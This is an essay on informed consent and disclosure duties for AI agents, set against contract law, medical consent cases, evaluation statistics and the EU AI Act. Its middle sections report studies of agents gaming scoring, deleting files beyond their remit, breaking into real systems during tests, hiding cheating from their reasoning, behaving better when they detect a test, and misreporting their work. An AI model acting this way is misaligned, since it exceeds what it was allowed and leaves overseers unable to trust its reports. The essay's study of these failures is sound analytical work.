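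This is a strong argument for a non-waivable duty to disclose, but a much weaker one for a cap on the uncertainty itself. The importer can still go ahead after being told about a fault, whereas a cap would stop her even if she understood the risk and wanted to take it.

Under a fixed duty to disclose every bad test result, a provider may run fewer tests. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, argued that people will spend less on finding things out if they must give the results away. I think this worry is more serious for someone like the tobacco merchant, whose profit came from knowing what the seller did not, than for a provider, which needs the tests to improve its own product. A duty that covers what the provider ought to know would also give it less to gain from ignorance.

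When nobody has the information, disclosure cannot help, and the jurists of gharar have the better case for a cap. But Ashhab's objection to charging a fee for guaranteeing goods would also void most insurance, including policies that protect people from ruin. Parliament's 1774 rule is more selective because it depends on whether the buyer already faces the danger or has created it by making the bet. The importer has to reorder stock with or without an agent, so she is not betting for its own sake. She may still be adding a new danger if the agent can empty an account that no clerk could have emptied.

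English law also varies the limit according to who is waiving it. An insurer cannot use a contract term to leave a consumer worse off than the disclosure rules of the 2012 and 2015 acts provide. It can do so with a business, but only if the term is clear and the insurer has taken sufficient steps to draw attention to it beforehand. This assumes that a business can protect its own interests once the insurer has pointed out the clause, which is plausible for a shipping line with its own lawyers. The importer would also count as a business, although she probably knows no more about AI agents than her customers do.

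## Informed consent in medicine and the test of material risk

American contract law often lets sellers keep quiet about what they know, but courts have required doctors to disclose more. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that a doctor must volunteer the information a patient needs. The judges reasoned that most patients have nobody else to explain an operation to them, and may be too ignorant, frightened or embarrassed to ask. The importer depends on her provider for information in much the same way.

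### Permission and paperwork

Writers on medical ethics usually break informed consent into five parts. The patient must be competent to decide, someone must disclose the relevant facts to her, and she must understand them, act voluntarily and authorize the treatment. Beauchamp and Faden's *Informed Consent* (1995) gives a longer list, which adds the doctor's recommendation and separates the patient's decision from her authorization. A patient might decide that an operation is her best option and still not tell the surgeon to go ahead.

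Doctors have often reduced informed consent to disclosure. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Disclosure is not enough for consent, because a doctor can explain an operation perfectly to someone who never agrees to it. It is not always necessary either. Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, notes that a patient who is a specialist in the field may already know everything the doctor would tell her.

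*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) sets three conditions for an autonomous action: the person acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and is free of control by others. Informed consent, in the first sense of the term, is an autonomous authorization. The patient intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The standard is "substantial" because nobody could achieve complete understanding.

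In the second sense, informed consent is whatever approval satisfies the rules of a hospital or a legal system. A mature fifteen-year-old may understand an operation and authorize it, but her consent has no legal effect where the rules require an adult's. An adult who signs a form without reading it may satisfy the hospital's rules without authorizing what the form describes.

When the importer clicks "I agree", she consents in the second sense. Whether she also consents in the first depends on what she thought she was agreeing to. Beauchamp and Faden want institutions to model their rules on autonomous choice, but they also allow institutions to consider cost and efficiency. A provider therefore doesn't have to ensure that every customer fully understands the agent, though a click alone is weak evidence that a customer understood anything.

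### Three tests of what to disclose

Under the oldest test, a doctor must disclose what doctors customarily tell their patients. The English version is the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case. Under it, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what she did. In 1972, most American courts that recognized a duty to disclose also relied on custom.

Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without telling him that about 1 percent of such operations lead to paralysis. A day later Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. Within hours he had lost the use of his legs, and years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have deterred patients from surgery they needed.

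The judges in *Canterbury* doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and suspected that expert witnesses would present their own opinions as custom. They also objected that relying on custom gave doctors a decision that belonged to the patient. They held instead that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding about the treatment. They considered asking what the actual patient would have found significant, but thought this unfair to doctors, who could hardly know.

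The High Court of Australia was willing to consider that question in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), where the doctor did know of the risk. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. A surgeon offered to operate on that eye to improve its appearance and perhaps its sight. She questioned him "incessantly" about complications and asked whether something could cover her good eye during the operation, but she never asked whether surgery on one eye could damage the other. The operation led to sympathetic ophthalmia, a rare inflammation that can damage the other eye, and she lost the sight in her left eye.

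The High Court kept the reasonable-patient test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

The UK Supreme Court adopted both parts in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention this risk because she believed most women would then ask for a caesarean section and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities after losing oxygen.

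Montgomery had told her doctor more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The lower courts held that this did not count as asking about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court objected that such a rule fails the patients who most need information, since those who know least are the least able to ask precise questions. The importer is similarly unlikely to ask whether her agent forgets old orders unless she already knows that agents do this.

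A provider will find the second part of the test harder to apply than a surgeon does. If the importer has told a salesman that she keeps all the firm's cash in one account, even a small chance of a runaway payment matters to her, though most customers would not care about it. But a provider that signs up thousands of customers through a website learns very little about any of them. Unless it asks how they will use the agent, it can only guess what a typical customer would want to know.

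None of these tests determines whether consent is legally valid. The High Court of Australia said that a patient's consent to an operation may be valid once she knows in broad terms what the procedure is. A surgeon who then fails to warn her of a material risk has been negligent but has not committed battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent.

To win damages, the patient must also show that the warning would have changed the decision. Under Canterbury, the test is what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. Montgomery won partly because her doctor testified that her patient would have chosen a caesarean. The same approach could work for the importer. Her suppliers could rely on the agent's orders, and she could claim her losses from a provider that had hidden a material fault if she showed that she would have refused or restricted the agent had she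 known about it.

### Which alternatives to mention

*Montgomery* also required doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives, but did not settle who decides which ones are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court considered that question in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mr. McCulloch went into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist did not offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home, and his family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option.

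Some experts would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported the cardiologist. The judges unanimously held that this was enough. They gave the example of a patient with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers only four reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion agrees, the doctor need not mention the other six. Even if she prefers one of the four, she must describe them all, with their risks and benefits.

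The judges did not want to make doctors explain treatments they considered inappropriate, or to overwhelm patients with options. *Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the case, argues that the decision is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and could undo much of the progress *Montgomery* made. The commentary has a point, since a patient cannot weigh an option she has never heard of, and a doctor's own values may affect which options she finds reasonable. But somebody has to narrow the options, and a doctor who does so has to satisfy a responsible body of her colleagues.

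The argument for trusting a provider's shortlist is weaker. There is no established profession to judge the shortlist, and the provider may earn more if the importer does not hear about a cheaper version of the agent that only drafts orders for her approval. She needs to know about that version to judge whether the risk of automatic payment is worth taking.

### Why no percentage marks the line

The judges in *Montgomery* held that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and the figures in the cases below support that view. Four of the older American cases come from a footnote in *Canterbury*, and the *Montgomery* judges discussed the English case, *Chester v Afshar*.

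| Case | What the patient risked | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montgomery* | Baby's shoulders getting stuck | About 1 in 10 | Doctor should have warned |
| *Bowers v. Talmage* | Death, paralysis or other injury | 1 in 33 | Doctor should have warned |
| *Chester v Afshar* | A seriously bad result from surgery | 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 | Doctor should have warned |
| *Yeates v. Harms* | Loss of an eye | 1 in 67 | Doctor not liable |
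| *Canterbury* | Paralysis | About 1 in 100 | Left to a jury |
| *Starnes v. Taylor* | A perforated esophagus | 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 | Doctor not liable |
| *Rogers* | Loss of sight in the good eye | About 1 in 14,000 | Doctor should have warned |
| *Stottlemire v. Cawood* | Aplastic anemia, a blood disorder | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

The danger in *Yeates* was about 210 times as likely as the one in *Rogers*, yet only the surgeon in *Rogers* was liable. The outcomes differed partly because the courts did not all use the same test. What the patient already knew may also have affected the result in *Yeates*, since the D.C. Circuit cites the case for the rule that a doctor need not discuss a hazard the patient has already discovered.

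But Whitaker also had more to lose than most people, because she was risking the only eye she could use. Her surgeon accepted that, apart from death under the anesthetic, losing that eye was the worst outcome she could suffer. She also had a fairly good alternative, which was to leave her right eye alone and carry on with a life she had managed for nearly forty years.

The 1 percent figure in *Canterbury* is not a cutoff either. The court ordered a new trial because reasonable people could disagree about whether Spence should have disclosed the risk, and in *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978) it said it had treated this as an open question on the evidence. In *Scott v. Wilson*, another case from the footnote, a 1 percent chance of hearing loss required a warning.

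The size of a risk also depends on how one describes it. The lower courts in *Montgomery* looked at the small chance of grave injury to the baby, which was about 0.2 percent for nerve damage to the arm and below 0.1 percent for cerebral palsy or death. The UK Supreme Court looked at shoulder dystocia itself, an emergency that is frightening and dangerous for the mother even if the baby recovers.

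A provider could make its agent look safer by dividing failures into narrow types. Suppose it reports that three orders in a thousand are duplicates, three go to the wrong supplier and three have the wrong quantity. If the errors do not overlap, nine orders in a thousand are wrong. *Canterbury* partly addresses this, because its test covers a "cluster of risks" as well as a single one.

Repetition also increases the risk. Whitaker had one operation, whereas the importer's agent places 400 orders a year. If each order carried an independent 1 in 14,000 chance of emptying her account, she would face a chance of about 1 in 35 over the year. A provider that quotes only the risk per order gives her an accurate figure but hides most of what she needs to know.

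A doctor who uses an AI system to help read a scan may not have to tell the patient. *Rogers* and *McCulloch* both treat diagnosis as a matter of professional skill, which suggests that a doctor need not mention every tool she uses. She might have to disclose the AI system if it creates a risk of its own, if a reading by a human specialist is a reasonable alternative, or if the patient has already expressed distrust of AI.

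A fact is material under the legal tests if it would be significant to someone choosing a treatment. Researchers could study whether the use of AI meets this standard by describing the same treatment to two groups, mentioning the AI to only one, and comparing how many people in each group accept. This would be more useful than asking patients whether they would like to be told about AI. Their answers would not settle the question, because people may want to know many things that would not affect their decision.

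### When the doctor does not know either

A doctor cannot disclose a risk that nobody has discovered. The D.C. Circuit recognized this in *Canterbury*, but added that a doctor might still be at fault for not knowing.

English judges drew a similar distinction in *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018), which the UK Supreme Court later summarized. Medical experts establish which risks the doctor knew or should have known, and the court then decides which of those were material. Mrs. Duce had a hysterectomy in 2008 that left her in serious and permanent pain. Her doctors had warned her about normal pain after surgery but not about chronic pain. She lost her claim because gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand that risk well enough for a court to require a warning. The judges also found that she would have had the operation even if she had been warned.

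Millum and Bromwich give the example of an experimental drug, where people can validly consent to risks that nobody knows yet. Researchers running the first human trial can still tell volunteers that no one has taken the drug before, what the animal tests found, and which harms seem most likely.

So "we do not know" can be sufficient disclosure if it is true, the speaker has made a reasonable effort to find out, and the statement identifies what is unknown. For example, "We have tested this agent for only a month, so we do not know whether it will lose track of older orders" tells the importer what to watch for, whereas "AI can make mistakes" is too general to do so.

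For failures that nobody has imagined, the provider can only describe its experience, such as how many firms have used the agent, for how long and for what kinds of purchase. The importer can then judge how much of her own use falls outside that experience.

She also needs to be able to stop delegating. People in medical research may withdraw at any time, and Eyal suggests that they may not be able to waive this right. But withdrawing does not remove a drug from the body, so early trials often begin with a very small dose. The importer can similarly start with a low spending limit and raise it as the evidence improves.

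Since 2018, American federal rules have allowed someone who gives blood for one study to consent to its use in future, still unplanned studies without approving each one. The donor cannot know what those studies will be, but they will not require drawing more blood, and the main remaining risk is probably to her privacy. Her ignorance is therefore easier to accept than that of a patient who lets a surgeon perform any future operation he likes. Eyal notes that bioethicists usually disapprove of such general permission and prefer patients to keep making specific decisions.

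A patient may also know that information exists and not want it. The judges in *Montgomery* held that a doctor need not discuss risks with someone who makes clear that she would rather not. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* quotes the objection that a person who chooses to remain ignorant leaves what happens to chance, and so follows "a path without autonomy". Eyal sets out one possible reply, that informed consent is the patient's right and not her duty, so she may waive the explanation. This reply is easiest to accept if she can change her mind and ask for the explanation later.

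Some philosophers go further and hold that a patient who tries to understand and fails can still consent, as long as she knows how poorly she understands. Conscious ignorance in contract law similarly requires a person to be aware that her knowledge is limited. An importer who never opened a link to the agent's test results has not declined the information if she had no idea the link led to anything important.

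### What consent waives

In 2007 the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argued that this approach expects too much of consent. No consent can be fully specific, because every description of an action leaves something out. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to a particular kind of suture thread, and a surgeon who names the thread still leaves out other details, such as the temperature of the room.

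On their account, consent sets aside particular rules for a particular purpose. Surgeons may not normally cut people open, and the patient waives that rule for her operation while keeping the others in force. Consent serves mainly to protect her from assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. Eyal also finds in their book an argument that she does not need to hear or understand a list of risks to be protected in this way, as long as she can easily get the information if she suspects abuse.

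The idea of a waiver fits the importer's case well. Normally nobody else may spend the firm's money, but she waives that rule so that the agent can reorder stock and pay suppliers. If the agent used the account to buy advertising, it would exceed her permission, however much she knew about its error rate.

The test of material risk has never required fully specific consent, so the impossibility of such consent is not a good objection to it. The judges in *Canterbury* refused to demand "full" disclosure because discussing every remote risk would be unrealistic. Patients do not choose an operation based on the type of suture thread, but a chance of paralysis may change their minds.

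Easy access to information is also not enough. A patient who suspects nothing will not look anything up, just as Montgomery could not ask about a complication she had not heard of. Eyal raises another doubt. Suppose a doctor explains an operation very well but notices that the patient still misunderstands a serious risk. Most people think the doctor should try again, although nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Preventing abuse cannot explain that duty by itself, though a defender of Manson and O'Neill's view could add another reason for it.

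The two accounts may be compatible. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* makes a similar point about a theory that divides consent into several functions, including "control and authorization". It argues that autonomous authorization is already the basic meaning of informed consent, so the theory and the standard view differ mainly in emphasis. Likewise, Manson and O'Neill explain what the importer has permitted, while the test of material risk covers what the provider should have told her beforehand.

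How much the provider should have told the importer depends on what she is permitting. Eyal concludes that informed consent has no single threshold. The requirements are stricter when an intervention is riskier or affects the person's life more, and when the professional has a conflict of interest or works without supervision. The provider profits from the sale, and its agent pays suppliers without anyone checking first, so the importer is entitled to a fuller explanation than a customer whose agent only drafts orders for approval.

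## What can be known about a model's behavior before relying on it

A provider can warn the importer about a failure only if somebody has found it. Providers look for failures mainly through evaluations, which test how an AI system behaves on a set of tasks. An evaluation gives a count, such as three failures in 300 attempts, for one version of the system under the conditions of the test. The importer wants a forecast for her own orders over the next year, and deriving one from the count requires several assumptions.

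### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose the provider runs its ordering agent on 300 trial orders and every one is right. The agent may be perfect, but an agent that fails 1 percent of the time would also get through 300 independent trials without a mistake about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting every order right, not that there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 1 percent.

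At that rate, which a perfect score on 300 trials does not rule out, the importer would get about four bad orders a year on average, with a 98 percent chance of at least one in any given year.

As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. The importer can live with that limit if the failures are surplus cartons of mugs, but she needs a much lower limit for payments that empty her account. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of even one such payment in a year is below 5 percent, she would need about 23,400 trials without one, which is 58 years of her orders. Only the provider could run that many, and only if it can simulate them cheaply.

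These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the provider ran 30 different orders ten times each, and the agent handles a given order the same way every time, only 30 of the 300 trials are independent, and the limit rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent.

The figures also hold only if the trials resemble real use. If every trial starts with an empty order history, no number of trials can show that an agent forgets old orders, as the one at the Stockholm café did. The jurists who accepted one ripe palm as evidence about a whole orchard made a similar assumption, but they had seen how dates ripen, and nobody has comparable experience of a newly released model.

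### Right once and right every time

A failure rate is an average, so two agents with the same rate can fail in very different ways. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and from those answers the researchers estimated how often it would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

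The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On average, they got all sixteen answers right for 86 percent of the groups.

If its errors fell at random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would give sixteen right answers in a row only about 61 percent of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

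If the importer's agent sometimes misreads a quantity, she could have it prepare each order twice and hold any order where the two versions differ. That check would not catch the error if the agent always reads one supplier's "case of 12" as a single mug. Having a second model check the orders may not catch it either. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they had little trouble with the other three.

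Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy tasks. About 73 percent of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters less for an agent that works from written stock records. The models also answered single questions without tools, whereas an ordering agent works in many steps, and a mistake in one can carry over into the next.

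### How often agents cheat

An agent that can do a task properly can also take a shortcut instead. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent.

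Cheating here meant tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An ordering agent might similarly make room in the month's budget by canceling an order the warehouse needs.

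A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its cheating, as the figures for seven models illustrate. The first two columns come from Kelly and colleagues, and the last from Gray Swan.

| Model | Right on one try | Right all sixteen times | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
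| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were fairly close on the easy questions, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about fifteen times as often. An importer who knows only that her agent runs on "a leading AI model" therefore has almost no information about how likely it is to cheat.

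Twenty-five scenarios are enough to distinguish a cheating rate of 1 percent from one of 60 percent, but smaller differences remain uncertain. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, as does a model that cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. An importer could safely use the first model if her work never resembled that scenario, but it would be useless to her if her work always did. She cannot easily check whether it does, because Gray Swan doesn't publish its test items, to keep them out of training data. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

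The measured rate of cheating also depends on how hard the testers look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how Dreadnode, a company that sells security products, audited 22 models on a set of security exercises. The models cheated on 37.1 percent of the exercises they passed. Earlier audits of the same set found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful ones. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the differences are large enough that a buyer should ask how the testers arrived at a low figure.

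Dreadnode also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more after some of the warnings. The importer should tell her agent what it may not do, but she cannot treat the instruction as a guarantee.

### From the test to the warehouse

Some models behave differently when they have reason to think they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut. Telling the models, in one added sentence, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the newer version's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but the older version's only from 57 to 53 percent.

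The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task. It also does not show how often the model recognizes a test without being told. But if it often does, and then cheats less, its published cheating rate will understate how often it cheats in real work. Running more trials would reduce sampling error but would not correct this bias.

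Tests can also miss the situations that matter. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one per 47,000 runs.

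The incidents behind that figure were extremely rare mainly because the circumstances that led to them were rare. When Anthropic's researchers recreated parts of the most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. A failure rate depends on the mix of situations an agent faces as well as on the agent, and it can change completely when that mix changes.

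Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether an exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to attack anything, and its released models have safeguards that were off during the tests.

The importer could still accidentally set up a task with no permitted solution. Suppose she tells the agent never to run out of mugs and to buy only from approved suppliers, and then every approved supplier sells out. She can include that case in her trial if she thinks of it.

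In real use, an agent may also encounter people who want it to fail. A dishonest supplier could hide instructions to the agent in an invoice. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants tried to make 24 models break their rules. They succeeded on 0.3 percent of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who could try 230 times would have an even chance of breaking the most resistant model at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the true chance may be higher.

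Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying agents in real use instead of staged tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded checks on their work in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a software test that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the whole set. An ordering agent that did the same would remove an item it could not find from the list, then report that it had reordered everything. These rates come from programming and may not hold for purchasing.

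### Whether the model's reasoning fills the gap

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so the importer or her provider might hope to spot problems in advance by reading it. This sometimes works. In an example from OpenAI, a model is told not to use code for a calculation. In its reasoning, it considers whether anyone would find out if it did, concludes that they would, and decides to obey. Someone who saw only the answer would not know how much the model's obedience depended on the chance of being caught.

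Such reasoning can be incomplete, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. Training can also make it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for cheating accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run, while mentions of cheating in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of cheating that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

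Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, and it did not produce a released model. But a customer normally cannot know whether something similar happened while her provider's model was in training.

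The security incidents raised the same difficulty. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, which matched their written reasoning, but it later withdrew that explanation. For the most serious incident, researchers reran the model from points partway through and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model usually continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that one of its automatic monitors would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

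Asking an agent afterwards whether it broke the rules is no more dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks and counted it as cheating when a model left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

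Records of what an agent did are more useful than its own account. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by an organization that tests AI systems, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the catalog effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught every case. For the importer, that means comparing the agent's weekly summary with her bank statement and the suppliers' confirmations.

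### When the provider updates the model

All this evidence is about particular versions of a model, and providers replace versions often. Behavior can change a lot from one version to the next. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 got all sixteen answers right for 50 percent of the groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 74 percent. Faisal reports a cheating rate of 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

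Sometimes the provider, rather than the customer, decides to replace a model. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired one of the models they had used to develop the questions and redirected requests for it to a newer one. A provider can also change an agent's behavior without replacing the model. Lowering the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering cut its score on all sixteen answers from 80.5 to 63.1 percent. A provider could do this to the importer's agent overnight to save money, without changing the product's name.

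The newer versions in these examples are better on average, but an importer can still lose from an update if the new version mishandles a kind of order that the old one got right. Updates also make her own experience go out of date. If the provider changes the model every two months, she sees about 67 orders from each version. Even if all of them are right, they rule out only failure rates above about 4.4 percent. She would benefit from keeping a set of past orders, including the awkward ones, and rerunning them after each update. To do that, she depends on the provider to tell her when an update has happened.

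### The agent and the clerk

Firms have always relied on people whose behavior they could not fully predict, including clerks who misread invoices, fall ill or steal. On accuracy alone, the AI agent may well be the safer choice. When Kelly and colleagues gave the main question from each group to people with only pen and paper, individuals were right 90.8 percent of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The researchers did not have people answer repeatedly, so they could not measure human consistency.

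The importer can judge people more easily, however, because she has spent her life among them. If a clerk can untangle a complicated tax dispute, the importer can safely assume that he can count boxes in a photograph. That inference fails for AI models. In the study, the types of question that people found easier tended to be harder for models. Models almost always solved the logic puzzles that people got wrong, and did badly at counting objects, which people found easy.

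If a clerk has placed 400 orders a year for ten years, his references also describe the same person the importer would be hiring, though they don't include an exact count of his errors. The provider can run thousands of trials on an exact copy of the agent the importer will use, whereas no clerk would agree to complete 300 mock orders. The AI agent could therefore have the better record, if the provider tests each version properly and the tests resemble the importer's work.

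The clerk is also personally liable. He could not repay $200,000, so his liability matters less as compensation than as an incentive. He could lose his job and reputation, which gives him a reason to be careful when nobody is checking and to ask about an order that looks odd. An AI agent may also stop and ask, depending on how its developer has trained it, but not because it would have to pay for the mistake. The provider could take on that liability by contract, and can usually pay far more than a clerk could. It would then have a financial reason to find the agent's faults before its customers do.

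A fault in a widely used model can also affect thousands of firms on the same day, whereas a clerk's bad habits affect only one office. Suppliers may then receive many duplicate orders at once, which careless clerks making separate mistakes would not have caused.

### Who can find out what

The provider is in the best position to learn about rare failures. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, the importer would encounter it about once in 25 years, but a provider with a thousand customers like her would have about 40 cases a year. The provider also knows which version is running, how much reasoning it has paid for, and which tests the agent failed. Disclosure law governs how much of this it must pass on.

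The provider's own records may not show that a model has failed. An order for 2,000 mugs looks the same whether or not the customer needed them, so the provider has to hear about the mistake from her.

The importer knows how many mugs she needs, which supplier uses confusing units and what loss would close the firm, so she can test the agent on those points better than the provider can. She can also learn from other users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and rates about a fifth of them as significant or severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so she can't get a failure rate from them, but she can use them to find things to try in her trial.

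Even the provider cannot answer some of the importer's questions. Anthropic says that building tests representative of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. Researchers also cannot yet reliably predict which bad habits a given course of training will produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that the subject still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. No one can estimate the rate of a failure that no one has imagined, and the importer may be the first to encounter one if she connects the agent to a supplier in a new country or to an account that holds all her cash.

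## What providers and professionals must disclose about AI

The provider holds most of the information the importer would want about her agent, so it matters whether any law requires the provider to share it. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, sets out the most detailed duty to do so. The duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and as of December 2026 it does not yet apply.

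An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists these uses in Annex III, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A system can also be high-risk as part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I). The agent at the Stockholm café could therefore be high-risk when it hires staff, which is an employment use, but not when it orders mugs or tomatoes, which neither annex covers.

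### Instructions for a high-risk system

The Act calls a firm that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. Under the provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must give deployers clear and complete instructions, which include:

- what the system is for
- how accurate it was in tests, how accurate the deployer can expect it to be, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change this
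- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- how people should oversee it
- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider has planned in advance
- what maintenance and software updates it needs

The accuracy requirement is close to what the importer needs, because the provider must give a forecast and the conditions that would make it less reliable. A provider might write that it expects 99 percent of orders to be right, but fewer once the order history grows long. However, Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to state how many trials support the figure, and 50 trials without an error are much weaker evidence than 5,000. The item on dangers also leaves out purely financial ones, so a provider could comply without discussing the chance that its system empties a bank account.

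The Act also limits the uncertainty itself. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce a high-risk system's dangers until the remaining ones are acceptable, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that such requirements address. But "acceptable" and "appropriate" leave about as much to judgment as al-Baji's test for excessive gharar, and for most uses in Annex III the provider makes that judgment about its own product.

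### What a job applicant can find out

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must have a competent person oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people too.

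A job applicant would therefore learn that the employer used AI on her application. She would not necessarily learn how often the system is wrong, because that figure is in the instructions, which go to the employer. Article 26 also does not require the employer to get her permission, so notifying her does not amount to getting her informed consent.

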